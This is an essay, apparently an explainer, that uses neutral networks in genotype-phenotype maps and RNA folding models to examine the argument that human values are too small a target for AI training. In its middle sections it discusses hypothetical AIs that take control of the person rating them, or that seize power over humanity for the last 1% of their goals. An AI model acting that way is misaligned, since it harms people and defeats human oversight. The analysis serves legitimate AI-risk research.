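# Neutral networks in genotype–phenotype maps and the size of a target in parameter space

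## Genotypes, phenotypes and how the size of a target is measured

A genotype is the heritable specification of a system, such as an RNA sequence or a table of which genes switch which others on and off. The outcome it produces is its phenotype, and the rule that assigns a phenotype to each genotype is the genotype–phenotype map. In many biological models there are vastly more genotypes than phenotypes, so many genotypes share a phenotype. A neutral network is a set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations, so a lineage can move through the network without losing the phenotype. Biologists study genotype–phenotype maps mainly to understand how new forms evolve, but the maps also bear on how hard it is to hit a target in a very large space of possibilities. That question also arises outside biology, for instance in the argument that human values are too small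 a target for AI training to hit.

### Salisbury's puzzle and Maynard Smith's answer

Biologists encountered the problem in proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. In *Natural Selection and the Complexity of the Gene* (1969), the biologist Frank Salisbury argued that two basic beliefs of his field conflicted. One was that natural selection acts on genes supplied by random mutation. The other was that each gene has a unique sequence of nucleotides, the four kinds of unit that make up DNA. The possible protein sequences outnumber all the proteins that can have existed since life began by many orders of magnitude. If genes were as unique as they appeared, Salisbury argued, they would be "too unique to come into being by chance mutations", and selection would have nothing to act on.

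*Bad Science, Worse Philosophy* (Carrier, 2000), a review of improbability arguments about the origin of life, reports Salisbury's estimate of 1 in 10^415 as the odds for a DNA molecule of 1,000 nucleotides, given the age and extent of the known universe. Salisbury specified that the figure holds only if exactly one such molecule will do. The estimate depends heavily on this condition, because the odds improve in proportion to the number of molecules that would work equally well.

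The British biologist John Maynard Smith sent the journal a reply within two weeks. In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, Maynard Smith (1970) assumed that evolution had happened by mutation, selection and drift, and asked what must then be true of working proteins. He compared them to the words in a game where the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and every word along the way must be real: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Similarly, if a better protein lies two changes away and either change alone ruins the protein, selection will usually remove the ruined intermediate before the other change can occur. Working proteins must therefore form a network that evolution can cross one change at a time, with a working protein at every step.

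He also gave a condition for such a network to exist. Let N be the number of proteins one mutation away from a working protein, and f the fraction of those that are at least as good in some environment. If fN is greater than 1, a working protein has on average more than one such neighbour, and the network stays connected. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible substitutions (19 alternatives at each of 100 places), of which the genetic code allows roughly 1,000 in a single step. So about one neighbour in a thousand has to work, which is a much weaker requirement than the size of protein space would suggest.

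Maynard Smith defined f in two ways. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), he defined it as the fraction of all possible sequences that work, and wrote that if fN fell below 1, working proteins would be small islands in a sea of nonsense. By 1970 he was counting only the neighbours of a protein that already works, and he added that the fraction of all sequences that work was probably much lower than one in a thousand. A target can be very rare in the whole space and still be common around each of its members, but Salisbury's puzzle depends on treating the two fractions as the same.

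### The basic quantities

For sequences of length L written in an alphabet of k letters (k = 4 for RNA and k = 20 for proteins), the genotype space is the set of all k^L sequences. The distance between two genotypes is the number of positions at which they differ, which is also the smallest number of single-letter mutations needed to turn one into the other. Genotypes at distance 1 are neighbours, and each genotype has (k − 1)L of them. Genotype spaces contain a huge number of sequences, but no two are more than L mutations apart. The review *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of RNA of length 79: a collection with one molecule of every possible sequence would outweigh the Earth, but any sequence could be turned into any other with at most 79 mutations.

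Investigators can define a phenotype as finely or as coarsely as they choose, and all the quantities below change with this choice. In the word game, WORD and GENE share the phenotype "is an English word" but not the phenotype "means what WORD means". Maynard Smith's network used a coarse phenotype, since it joined proteins that have different functions.

The neutral set of a phenotype is the set of all genotypes that produce it. A neutral network is a part of that set in which a series of single mutations can lead from any genotype to any other without losing the phenotype. Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues (2018), in *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces*, use "neutral network" more broadly, for the whole neutral set, even when it is split into disconnected pieces. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic correlations greatly increase mutational robustness*, use the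 term only for a single connected piece. The narrower usage is safer because a population that changes by single mutations can only explore the piece it is in.

The mutational robustness of a genotype is the share of its neighbours that have the same phenotype. The robustness of a phenotype is the average of this share over its neutral set. By the standard definition in the literature on these maps, the fraction f of a phenotype is the size of its neutral set divided by the size of the whole space. This matches the 1962 definition of f, while the 1970 definition is closer to robustness. Since fractions are often very small, it is convenient to express them in bits, as −log2 f, which is the number of times one must halve the space to get a region of that size. A target that fills half the space is 1 bit, and one that fills a thousandth of it is about 10 bits. Salisbury's unique gene of 1,000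 nucleotides, each a choice among four, is 2,000 bits.

### Four things that "large" can mean

When someone calls a neutral set large, they may mean that it contains many genotypes, that it takes up a large fraction of the space, that its members are connected, or that a genotype picked at random needs only a few changes to reach the nearest member. Even a very simple model shows that these four properties don't always occur together.

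Manrubia and colleagues explain the general features of genotype–phenotype maps with a model in which l of the L positions in a sequence are fixed, meaning that any change there alters the phenotype. The other L − l positions are free and can hold any of the k letters without altering it. The neutral set therefore contains k^(L − l) genotypes, a fraction k^(−l) of all sequences.

With L = 100, k = 4 and l = 50, the neutral set has 4^50 members, about 1.3 × 10^30, but the whole space has 4^100, so f is about 8 × 10^-31, a target of 100 bits. Someone drawing sequences at random would need about 10^30 draws on average to get one that works. The set is also connected, because one can change the free positions one letter at a time, in any order, without losing the phenotype. Half of all mutations fall on free positions, so the robustness is 1/2. A random sequence has the wrong letter at a given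 fixed position with probability 3/4, so it is on average 37.5 changes away from the nearest member, and never more than 50.

The neutral set therefore contains many genotypes but is a tiny fraction of the total. It is connected, and it lies at a moderate distance from a typical starting point. By Maynard Smith's 1962 criterion it would be split into isolated islands, because f times the 300 neighbours of each genotype is around 10^-28. It easily meets the 1970 criterion, because 150 of the 300 neighbours work.

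Small changes to the rule change some of these quantities but not others. If the sequence grows to 1,000 positions with the same 50 fixed, the number of genotypes that work rises to about 10^572, but the fraction and the distance stay the same. A count of genotypes, however large, is therefore no evidence about the fraction unless one also knows the size of the space.

Suppose instead that each of the 100 positions accepts two of the four letters. The neutral set now has 2^100 members, which equals 4^50, so its size and its fraction of all sequences are unchanged. But robustness falls to 1/3, and a random sequence is now an average of 50 changes away from the set. The network also reaches further, since two members can differ at all 100 positions rather than at most 50 under the original rule.

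The same 4^50 genotypes could instead be scattered over the space at random. Greenbury and colleagues used this kind of map as their baseline, keeping the number of genotypes for each phenotype but placing them at random. In such a map, a neighbour of a working genotype is no more likely to work than any other sequence, so robustness equals f. Large connected networks appear only when f exceeds about 1/((k − 1)L), which is Maynard Smith's condition again and comes to 1/300 here. For the whole set to be connected, f has to exceed roughly 0.37 in a four-letter alphabet, whatever the length of the sequence. With f near 10^-30, almost every member of the scattered set is cut off from the rest. But the scattered set is closer to a random starting point than the connected one was, at about 20 changes instead of 37.5, because its members are spread evenly over the space instead of gathered in one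 region.

Even when a large fraction of sequences work, they may not be connected by single-letter changes. For example, if the four letters are numbered 0 to 3 and a sequence works only when its numbers add up to a multiple of 4, a quarter of all sequences work. But changing one letter shifts the sum by 1, 2 or 3, so no working sequence has a working neighbour.

| Rule (four-letter alphabet) | Number of genotypes | Bits | Connected? | Robustness | Average distance from a random sequence |
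|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 positions fixed | 1.3 × 10^30 | 100 | Yes | 1/2 | 37.5 |
| 50 of 1,000 positions fixed | about 10^572 | 100 | Yes | 0.95 | 37.5 |
| Two letters accepted at each of 100 positions | 1.3 × 10^30 | 100 | Yes | 1/3 | 50 |
| 4^50 genotypes of length 100 scattered at random | 1.3 × 10^30 | 100 | Almost all isolated | about 10^-30 | about 20 |
| Letters of a 100-letter sequence sum to a multiple of 4 | 4 × 10^59 | 2 | All isolated | 0 | 0.75 |

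The check-digit rule is artificial, and real maps seem to show the opposite pattern. Maynard Smith thought it almost certain that a neighbour of a working protein is more likely to work than a random sequence. Greenbury and colleagues found the analogous pattern in models of RNA and protein structure, where robustness was far higher than it would be if phenotypes were scattered at random among genotypes. This is a finding about particular maps, though, and does not follow from the definitions of the terms.

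### Estimating size when nobody can count

For anything as long as a real protein, neither enumeration nor blind sampling is feasible. A typical protein has several hundred amino acids, and *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* (2023) puts the number of sequences of length 300 at about 10^390. Manrubia and colleagues describe an estimate that avoids the count. Let the versatility v of a position be the average number of letters there that leave the phenotype unchanged. It is 1 for a fixed position, k for a free one, and usually something in between. The size S of the neutral set is then approximately

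S = v1 × v2 × v3 × … × vL

Dividing each factor by k gives the fraction, and each position adds log2(k/v) bits. In a four-letter alphabet, a fixed position adds 2 bits, a position that accepts two letters adds 1, and a free position adds none. The review reports that the product is a very good approximation in models of RNA folding, in a lattice model of proteins, and in toyLIFE, a simulated cell with its own genes, proteins and metabolism.

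The estimate is useful because it uses local information, namely which letters can change in genotypes that already work, to arrive at a fraction far too small for random sampling to detect. It assumes that the positions are more or less independent. Under the check-digit rule, for example, every position has a versatility of 1, so the estimate would be a single genotype when there are actually 4^99. The product also does not measure connection, which is perhaps the hardest of the four to establish for real molecules. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* (2024) notes that researchers have few tools for tracing mutational paths between distantly related proteins.

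Even the fraction is disputed for proteins. *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life* (2008) dismisses 20^100 and similar numbers as "straw men", based on a calculation that most sequences are useful in some way. The 2024 paper takes the more common view that most sequences do not fold stably and may not function at all. The two may differ partly because they define the phenotype differently, since "useful in some way" is about as coarse a definition as possible.

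### From sequences to parameters

The same terms apply to systems that have adjustable numbers in place of letters. The parameter space is the set of all settings of those numbers, and f becomes a share of its volume rather than a ratio of counts, because every region of positive volume contains infinitely many settings. If an outcome requires each of 30 numbers to lie within a particular tenth of its range, and leaves any others free, then f is 10^-30, again a target of about 100 bits. Two settings are connected if a continuous path joins them without losing the outcome. The value of f also depends on the range and weighting chosen for the settings, and different choices can give very different values for the same outcome.

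Whether a small f makes a target hard to hit depends on how the search proceeds. In blind, independent draws, the chance of success depends only on f, not on connection or distance. For a search that moves in small steps, particularly one with some guidance, f alone may be a poor guide to the chance of success. Maynard Smith made a similar distinction when he set aside the origin of the first working proteins as "a quite different problem" from their later evolution. The first proteins had no working neighbour to start from, so the fraction of all sequences that work was a real difficulty for them, whereas their descendants each needed only a working neighbour. Anyone who argues that a target is too small to hit, or large enough to hit easily, is relying on one of the four quantities, often without saying which.

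## The argument that human values are a small target

The small-target argument holds that values good for humans make up so small a part of all possible values that an AI is unlikely to acquire them. It concerns AI systems capable enough to determine how the future goes. Its proponents have developed it in pieces since about 2007, and the version below joins those pieces in what seems to be their strongest form:

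1. Human values are complex. Any set of goals that would lead a very capable AI to good results takes a large number of bits, K, to specify.
2. If nothing in the process that forms an AI's goals supplies those bits, the chance that the goals fit human values is about 2^−K.
3. Training, as developers now practise it, does not reliably supply them.
4. Near misses are bad. An AI that has most of the specification right and the rest wrong still produces a future with little value.

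If all four premises hold, an AI trained by present methods will almost certainly not have values that are good for humans. The argument resembles Salisbury's about genes, and the premise about near misses corresponds to his condition that only one molecule will do. Without that premise, many sets of values might serve nearly as well as the exact one, and each would enlarge the target.

### From mind design space to the complexity of value

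The idea of a space of possible minds is older than the field of AI safety. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) begins from a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman on the structure of that space. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much of the early thinking about AI risk, asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds on which all of humanity is a tiny dot. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, repeats the image. Yudkowsky then argued that if we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He concluded that people should hesitate before saying what AIs in general will do or want.

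Like a count of genotypes, that number can't be used to estimate fractions. It also counts descriptions rather than minds. Two programs with different code can behave identically, so there may be far fewer distinct minds than descriptions, and some kinds of mind may have many more descriptions than others. Yampolskiy, who treats all minds as software, argues that there are infinitely many of them. If so, the share of minds with good values has no meaning until someone chooses how to weight them.

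In 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. His *Complexity of value* gives the fullest account of the reasoning. It starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any level of ability can pursue almost any goal. That thesis alone does not make good goals hard to instil, since they might be very simple, but Yudkowsky thinks they are not. He cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake, among them consciousness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty, and argues that the items do not reduce to one another. For instance, an AI with little power that cared only about happiness might also promote freedom, because freedom often makes people happier. With enough power, it could produce more happiness by filling the world with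 brains set to maximum happiness, and it would no longer have a reason to promote freedom.

He illustrates how many separate facts are involved with an imaginary conversation in which a person tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more, a human in a simulated world. The person must then explain that relationships should be real, and what makes them good. Each answer adds something that the earlier ones did not imply.

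Many philosophers have tried to replace such a list with one principle, as Jeremy Bentham did with pleasure. Yudkowsky expects all these attempts to fail, partly because of a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and he notes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be compressed to 990 bytes. (The true figure is far lower, at most 1 in 2^80, because there are only 2^7920 strings of 990 bytes to encode 2^8000 strings of 1,000 bytes.) But this applies to strings drawn at random, whereas human values came from evolution and culture, which might have a fairly short description. Yudkowsky accepts that a small program might pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories until one yields a species like ours, but he sets this aside because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard vast numbers of thinking beings. So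 the K in the first premise is the length of the shortest specification that developers could acceptably use, which may be much longer than the shortest one that exists.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). The book's online supplement calls caring about people in the right way "a narrow target" (*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*).

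Reviews of the book prompted *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence of posts that Joe Rogero published on the forum LessWrong between 3 and 10 October 2025. Rogero opens by claiming that "good" is a smaller target than "smart", because being smart compresses better. Its core fits in one line: search the possible actions, find the one that most increases some quantity X, and take it. But his own values are overlapping and conflicting drives, and he doubts that they would fit into a handful of pages.

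The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the short description of "smart" leaves X unspecified and covers only an ideal method. Working systems also need extensive knowledge of the world, and Rogero grants that language models needed billions of parameters before they began to look intelligent. He also says that his case depends little on the comparison, and that the more important question is how hard goodness is to achieve in practice.

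Some readers have taken this argument as a prediction that AI would fail to understand human values, which today's language models seem to refute. Yudkowsky rejected this reading in May 2024, in a note added to his 2007 essay about a fictional wish-granting device. He wrote that the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for what an AI would have to want, not for what it could predict. An AI might therefore answer every question about human ethics correctly while pursuing something else.

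### From length of description to share of the space

The first premise is about description length, which is defined exactly by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. The conclusion is about probability, and the nearest equivalent in a neural network is the share of parameter space in which the network has the right goals. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both can be expressed in bits.

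The length of a phenotype's description can differ greatly from the size of the target in bits. Let both genotypes and phenotypes be strings of 1,000 binary digits, and suppose each genotype produces itself as its phenotype. The string of 1,000 zeros has a very short description, but only one genotype in 2^1000 produces it, so it is a target of 1,000 bits. Now take a string with no pattern, and change the map so that every genotype beginning with a 1 produces that string. Its description is still about 1,000 bits long, but half of all genotypes now produce it, so the target is 1 bit because the map now contains most of the information about the string.

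The small-target argument has a further gap when the target is a class of outcomes. Most strings of 1,000 digits have no pattern, so a random draw almost always yields a complicated string. Rogero likewise observes that complicated things are easy to get if one does not care which one. The argument works only if human values are one particular complicated thing, or one of a very few.

The second premise is that a long description implies a small share of the possibilities. This holds when someone feeds a computer random bits. The chance that the bits begin with a given program of K bits is exactly 2^−K, so an output that only long programs produce is very improbable. The premise assumes that an AI's goals form in a similar way when nobody knows how to steer the process. Rogero expects some readers to object that algorithmic complexity does not constrain machine learning in this way. Whether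 it does depends on how the parameter–function map, which assigns to each setting of a network's weights the function it computes, divides the space of weights. Counting arguments about what trained networks generalise to depend on the same thing.

Complexity also matters less than people making the argument usually suggest if an AI's goals are drawn at random. A random draw has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a goal that takes 30 bits to specify, so it would miss almost any simple goal that people had chosen in advance. Complexity matters more when developers have some control. If they can fix 50 bits of an AI's goals, they can fully specify the 30-bit goal, but a goal that takes thousands of bits would still be almost entirely unspecified.

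The length of a description also depends on what it can refer to. Matthew Barnett, a critic of the argument, argues that if developers had a function that reliably rated how good any state of the world is, an AI would only need the goal "maximise this", which is short however complicated the function is inside. He thinks that large language models have brought such a function closer. Yudkowsky answers that any such function needs some physical form, such as a person pressing a button, and that an AI with the goal of getting the button pressed may do so most easily by taking control of the person. He also says that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal.

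Defenders of the argument have made the same reply with an analogy from biology. Suppose a biologist wants a cow cell that grows into edible meat in a vat, and that this takes 500 particular gene variants. If a colleague supplies a program that scores how well any genome meets this goal, the biologist can describe the right genome briefly, as the one with the highest score. But cells are no more likely than before to acquire the 500 variants by chance. The relevant number of bits depends on the process that produces the genome, and a short description of the target does not change it. The analogy seems right, but only under its assumption that the biologist cannot read genomes cheaply enough to select cells by their score. If sequencing were cheap, the program would be extremely useful.

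The dispute is therefore about the third premise, that training does not supply the bits. Yudkowsky defends it by contrasting values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core, roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that match the evidence. Natural selection made humans good at finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and the same abilities later let them discover general relativity. He thinks values have no such core, so an AI that behaves well on familiar problems may fail on an unfamiliar one. Rogero adds that developers would have to either write human values down, which philosophers have not managed, or train an AI to work them out and act on them. He thinks human behaviour is a poor guide for that training because it comes from inconsistent drives. Neither shows that training supplies no bits at all, and critics reply that training steers an AI towards its target rather than drawing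 goals at random.

### How bad is a near miss?

Value fragility is the claim that a small error in the values pursued destroys most of the worth of the result. Yudkowsky supposes that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and says that an AI with only 950 of them might achieve 0% of the possible value instead of 95%. For example, the missing 50 bytes might specify that someone has to be conscious to experience the good life. The online supplement to the book adds that an AI with partly humanlike values would not necessarily set aside part of the future for humans, because the outcome it most prefers might contain no people.

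The figure of 1,000 bytes is only an illustration, but it shows that the fourth premise, fragility, matters most when the third is partly false. A thousand bytes is 8,000 bits, four times Salisbury's unique gene. If the last 50 bytes made no difference, a blind search would have to match only 7,600 bits, but it would still have no chance. Suppose instead that training supplies those 7,600 bits. The AI then has good values if the other 400 are optional, but if every bit counts, it still needs those 400, which are far too many to guess.

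A simple calculation shows how much tolerance for error enlarges a target. Suppose a set of values has 100 independent features, each with a range of possible settings, and the set is good when every feature lies within the acceptable part of its range. If the acceptable part is a tenth of the range, good sets make up 0.1^100 of all possible sets, a target of 332 bits. If it is half the range, they make up 0.5^100, a target of 100 bits, and the region is about 10^70 times larger. The last column of the table below is for a looser rule that allows any ten features to fall outside the acceptable part.

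| Acceptable part of each range | Bits if all 100 features must fit | Bits if any 10 may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 332 | 256 |
| 50% | 100 | 56 |
| 90% | 15 | 0.8 |

The number of features is the same throughout, so the values are equally complicated by that measure, but the target ranges from one that no blind search could hit to one that fills more than half the space. The bottom row also shows the effect of fragility in Yudkowsky's sense. When each feature is easy to satisfy, the chance of hitting the target is about 1 in 38,000 if all the features are needed, and better than even if most of them are enough. These figures assume that the features are independent. If they tend to be right or wrong together, the target is larger.

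Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, questioned in 2019 how complex and fragile value is. She observed that in the standard illustrations, a writer spends an hour describing the good life and leaves out something essential, such as consciousness or boredom. She thought a hundred people working for a hundred years might get quite close, and machine learning might do better. She compared the task with describing a face. A person who writes down what a face looks like may forget to mention nostrils, but a system trained on photographs produces something very facelike, even if slightly off. Its errors would be small and spread over many features, and the famous examples give little reason to think that such errors destroy everything.

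Grace also questioned the illustrations' assumption that an AI takes over the world abruptly and keeps its first values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, and the outcome depends on whether correction is faster than the growth of AI influence. The world already contains many forces that are imperfectly aligned with human values, such as corporations, along with laws and social pressures that restrain them. Grace did not claim to know which process would be faster. She considered it an empirical question that had received little analysis.

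A short piece of algebra helps to separate harmless errors from fatal ones. Let u be the true value of an outcome and v the AI's version of it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Let x be the outcome that maximises v, and y the one that is truly best. Then

u(x) ≥ v(x) − ε ≥ v(y) − ε ≥ u(y) − 2ε

so the AI's choice falls short of the best by at most 2ε, however hard the AI optimises. A disaster requires some outcome that the AI rates highly and that is in fact nearly worthless, such as a world of perfect lives with nobody conscious in them. Learned values may be accurate for all the situations in the training data and still have errors of this size far outside them, which is where a powerful AI could take the world. The face analogy does not settle whether they do, because a system that generates typical faces is not searching for the most extreme image that it would still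 classify as a face.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who reviewed the debate in 2021, thought the two sides were often answering different questions. He wrote that fragility measures how much a certain kind of disturbance changes the worth of the final outcome, given a starting state and some dynamics. The same flawed model of human values may be disastrous in an AI that maximises without limit but tolerable in one that optimises mildly. Someone who expects the first kind of AI will therefore call value fragile, while someone who expects many limited systems under human supervision will say it is not, even if they agree about values.

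John Wentworth, another researcher, preferred to ask which measure of distance makes value fragile, since two goals that a human would consider close may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world. Mutational robustness likewise depends on which genotypes count as neighbours.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. In his account of arguments about AI risk, fragility most directly supports the claim that the future would be worthless to humans after an AI with slightly wrong values had taken over. It gives much less support to the claim that an AI would take over in the first place. If takeover were very easy, an AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a world under human control might still seize power for the last 1%. Fragility would matter more if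 takeover were difficult and risky, because an AI that expected almost nothing from a human future would have more reason to gamble.

Only the first of these roles belongs to the small-target argument, and even there Carlsmith doubts that fragility holds for all values. An agent that wants at least one paperclip and an agent that wants as many as possible have very different goals, yet the second gives the first everything it wants. Similarly, an AI that cares even a little about how things go by human standards might leave humans with a good future, if it cares in the right way. Carlsmith also suspects that constantly using paperclips as the example makes fragility look more obvious than it is. It is much less clear how far an AI with a slightly distorted idea of honesty or helpfulness would depart from one with the correct idea, or how much optimisation that would take.

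The most detailed case for a narrow target comes from work on the value of the future in general, where AI is only one concern. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask what share of the futures open to a surviving humanity would be close to the best. Their benchmark is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of the benchmark's value, and a "mostly-great" one at least 50%. They weight futures by how likely each would be if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best, and conclude that mostly-great futures occupy a narrow range.

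Much of Moorhouse and MacAskill's case rests on single flaws that a rich and free society might never notice, such as mistreating digital minds or misunderstanding what makes a life go well. A society could also fall far short through scale alone. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a flourishing civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill call moral views "fussy" when they count few futures as mostly great, and "easygoing" when they count many. They find that most views with an upper limit on value are fussy too. The exceptions, which they consider rather implausible, limit the difference that humanity can make and weigh goods and bads together.

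They model the effect of single flaws by treating the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their reported figures match a model with five factors. The average future scores about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile, which serves as the best feasible future, is about 0.48. A future can do well on four factors and still lose nearly all its value because of the fifth, much as chronic pain can dominate an otherwise fortunate person's life.

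This supports only part of the fourth premise. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, so a future worth 50% is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They say that a future scoring far below 50% may still be wonderful in absolute terms, whereas the small-target argument works only if near misses are close to worthless. Their target is also much larger than the one in the other premises. In the five-factor model, about 1.6% of futures reach half the value of the best feasible one (a target of 6 bits), and about 0.17% reach nine tenths of it (9 bits). They suggest calling a moral view fussy if it counts fewer than 1% of futures as mostly great. A target of 1% is less than 7 bits, compared with 8,000 bits for Yudkowsky's illustrative specification.

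## The view that complex outcomes fill large connected regions: RNA folding

Some evolutionary theorists hold that most problems life has solved have astronomically many solutions, and that a series of small changes leads from one solution to the next. This is nearly the opposite of the premise of the small-target argument, that few specifications produce a complicated outcome. Peter Schuster and Walter Fontana, theorists who worked at the University of Vienna and the Santa Fe Institute, developed the view in the 1990s with computer models of RNA. The Zurich biologist Andreas Wagner later made it part of a general account of evolutionary innovation.

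In *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed*, Jörg, Martin and Wagner (2008) set out to test the intuition behind Salisbury's puzzle, that working molecules are rare in a vast sequence space. RNA suits this test because one molecule is both genotype and phenotype. Enzymes can copy its sequence, and the sequence folds into a structure that selection can act on.

In *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, Schuster and Fontana use a game to explain the advantage of having many solutions. The game has two boards, one for genotypes and one for phenotypes. The player moves a stone on the first board, a hidden machine turns each move into a move on the second, and the payoff depends only on the second. Many moves on the first board leave the stone on the second where it was. These moves don't change the payoff, but they change which moves are available next, so a player who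 would otherwise be stuck can keep making them until a better position is within reach.

### From a sequence to its fold

RNA is a chain of four kinds of base, written A, C, G and U. A pairs with U, and G pairs with C and, more weakly, with U. The chain can fold back on itself if the bases in one stretch can pair with those in another. A molecule's secondary structure is the list of which positions pair with which. In these models, the secondary structure is the phenotype, and Schuster and Fontana call it the molecule's shape.

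In a legal shape, each base has at most one partner, at least three unpaired bases lie between two partners, and pairs do not cross. One sequence usually has many legal shapes. The model assigns each a free energy, the sum of contributions from its parts, and selects the shape with the lowest total. Stacking neighbouring pairs lowers the energy, and the loop of unpaired bases that a stack closes off raises it. Chemists have measured these contributions. *Modelling 'evo-devo' with RNA* (Fontana, 2002) reports that stacking one G·C pair on another lowers the energy roughly three times as much as stacking A·U on A·U, and twice as much as a mixed stack.

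In the RNA sequence GGGGAAAACCCC, the first G can pair with the last C, the second G with the second-last C, and so on, which leaves the four As in a loop. This shape is usually written `((((....))))`, where brackets mark paired bases and dots mark unpaired ones. If an A·U stack lowers the energy by 1 unit, the three stacks formed by the four G·C pairs lower it by about 9 units, which is more than the loop raises it. With the outermost pair open, the stacks would lower the energy by only 6 units, and the loop's contribution would not change. The shape with four pairs therefore has the lowest energy.

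A program can't list every shape of a longer molecule, but it can find the lowest-energy one without doing so. Because pairs never cross, the bases inside a pair fold independently of those outside it. The program finds the lowest-energy fold for every short stretch, stores the results, and combines them into folds for longer stretches until it has covered the whole chain. The time this takes grows with the cube of the length. The lowest-energy shape often doesn't have the most pairs. Fontana gives the example of a transfer RNA of 77 bases, whose lowest-energy shape is unique and has 22 pairs, although 149,126 other shapes have the maximum of 26.

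The energy depends on how strongly the pairs stack, so different letters can hold the same shape together. If the second pair in the example changes from G·C to C·G, the sequence becomes GCGGAAAACCGC, which still has four strong pairs in the same places. But this swap takes two mutations, and after the first, a C faces a C and the pair breaks. Other swaps can happen one letter at a time. For example, G·C can become G·U and then A·U, as long as the shape survives the weaker G·U pair.

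A sequence is compatible with a shape if every pair in the shape joins two bases that can pair. Six ordered combinations of bases can pair, and an unpaired position can hold any of the four bases, so the example shape has 6^4 × 4^4 = 331,776 compatible sequences. Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, folded all 16.8 million sequences of length 12 by computer and found that 117,253 take this shape. The other compatible sequences have a lower energy in another shape or with no pairs.

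### Common shapes and short distances

Schuster, Fontana, Peter Stadler and Ivo Hofacker published the founding study, *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, in 1994. They folded large samples of random sequences to see how often each shape occurs. They also used inverse folding, in which a program starts from a random sequence and alters it step by step until it folds into a chosen shape. Repeating this from many starting points gives a collection of sequences that share a shape, and the distances between them indicate how widely the neutral set spreads. Finally, they followed neutral paths, accepting only changes that kept the shape, to see how far the paths led.

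Schuster and colleagues found a few common shapes and many rare ones. Sequences that share a shape appeared to be scattered randomly across sequence space, and extensive neutral networks ran throughout it. Any common shape could be reached from any starting sequence with far fewer mutations than the chain has positions. They concluded that even if useful shapes are sparse, evolution can hardly miss them.

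Their results apply to common shapes, meaning those with more sequences than the average shape. For sequences of 30 letters that use only G and C, folding every sequence gives 218,820 shapes. The common ones make up 10.4% of these shapes and account for about 93% of the sequences. Schuster and Fontana report that the general pattern hardly depends on the details of the model. It stays the same with different energy values, and even when the program maximises the number of pairs instead of minimising energy.

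Each shape has so many sequences because there are far fewer shapes than sequences. Schuster and Fontana give an upper bound of about 1.48 × n^(−3/2) × 1.85^n shapes for sequences of length n, compared with 4^n sequences. At length 100 that is about 8 × 10^23 shapes and 1.6 × 10^60 sequences, so an average shape has at least 2 × 10^36 sequences. These may still be as few as 1 in 8 × 10^23 of all sequences, which makes the shape a target of up to 79 bits.

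Shape-space covering is the finding that a random sequence is a short distance from some sequence that folds into any given common shape. At length 100, about 15 mutations are enough on average. Six of the 16 ordered combinations of two bases can pair, so if a shape has 24 pairs, a random sequence already has suitable bases for about nine of them, and one change can repair each of the other 15. Although the repaired sequence may not fold into the shape, this rough count explains most of the distance.

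A blind search for a given shape is no easier within 15 mutations of a starting sequence than across the whole space. Fontana writes that covering shrinks the haystack in which evolution must look for its needle by a factor of 10^37, but the number of sequences in it that fold into the target shape shrinks by a similar factor. About 4 × 10^24 sequences lie within 15 mutations of any given one, only about five for each possible shape. The short distance would help if there were some way to tell which 15 changes to make.

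Wagner doubts that covering matters much for evolution. In *New structural variation in evolutionary searches of RNA neutral networks*, Sumedha, Martin and Wagner count about 10^31 sequences within 20 mutations of a given sequence of length 100. A population of a billion bacteria that produced 1,000 new variants of the molecule in each generation would need about 10^28 generations to try most of them, far longer than the Earth has existed. They also point out that covering assumes a search can move in any direction, whereas an organism that depends on the molecule's old shape has to keep it until a better one appears. For this reason, they consider neutral networks more important than covering. Whether these networks exist depends on how the sequences that fold into the same shape connect to one another.

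### When a neutral set is connected

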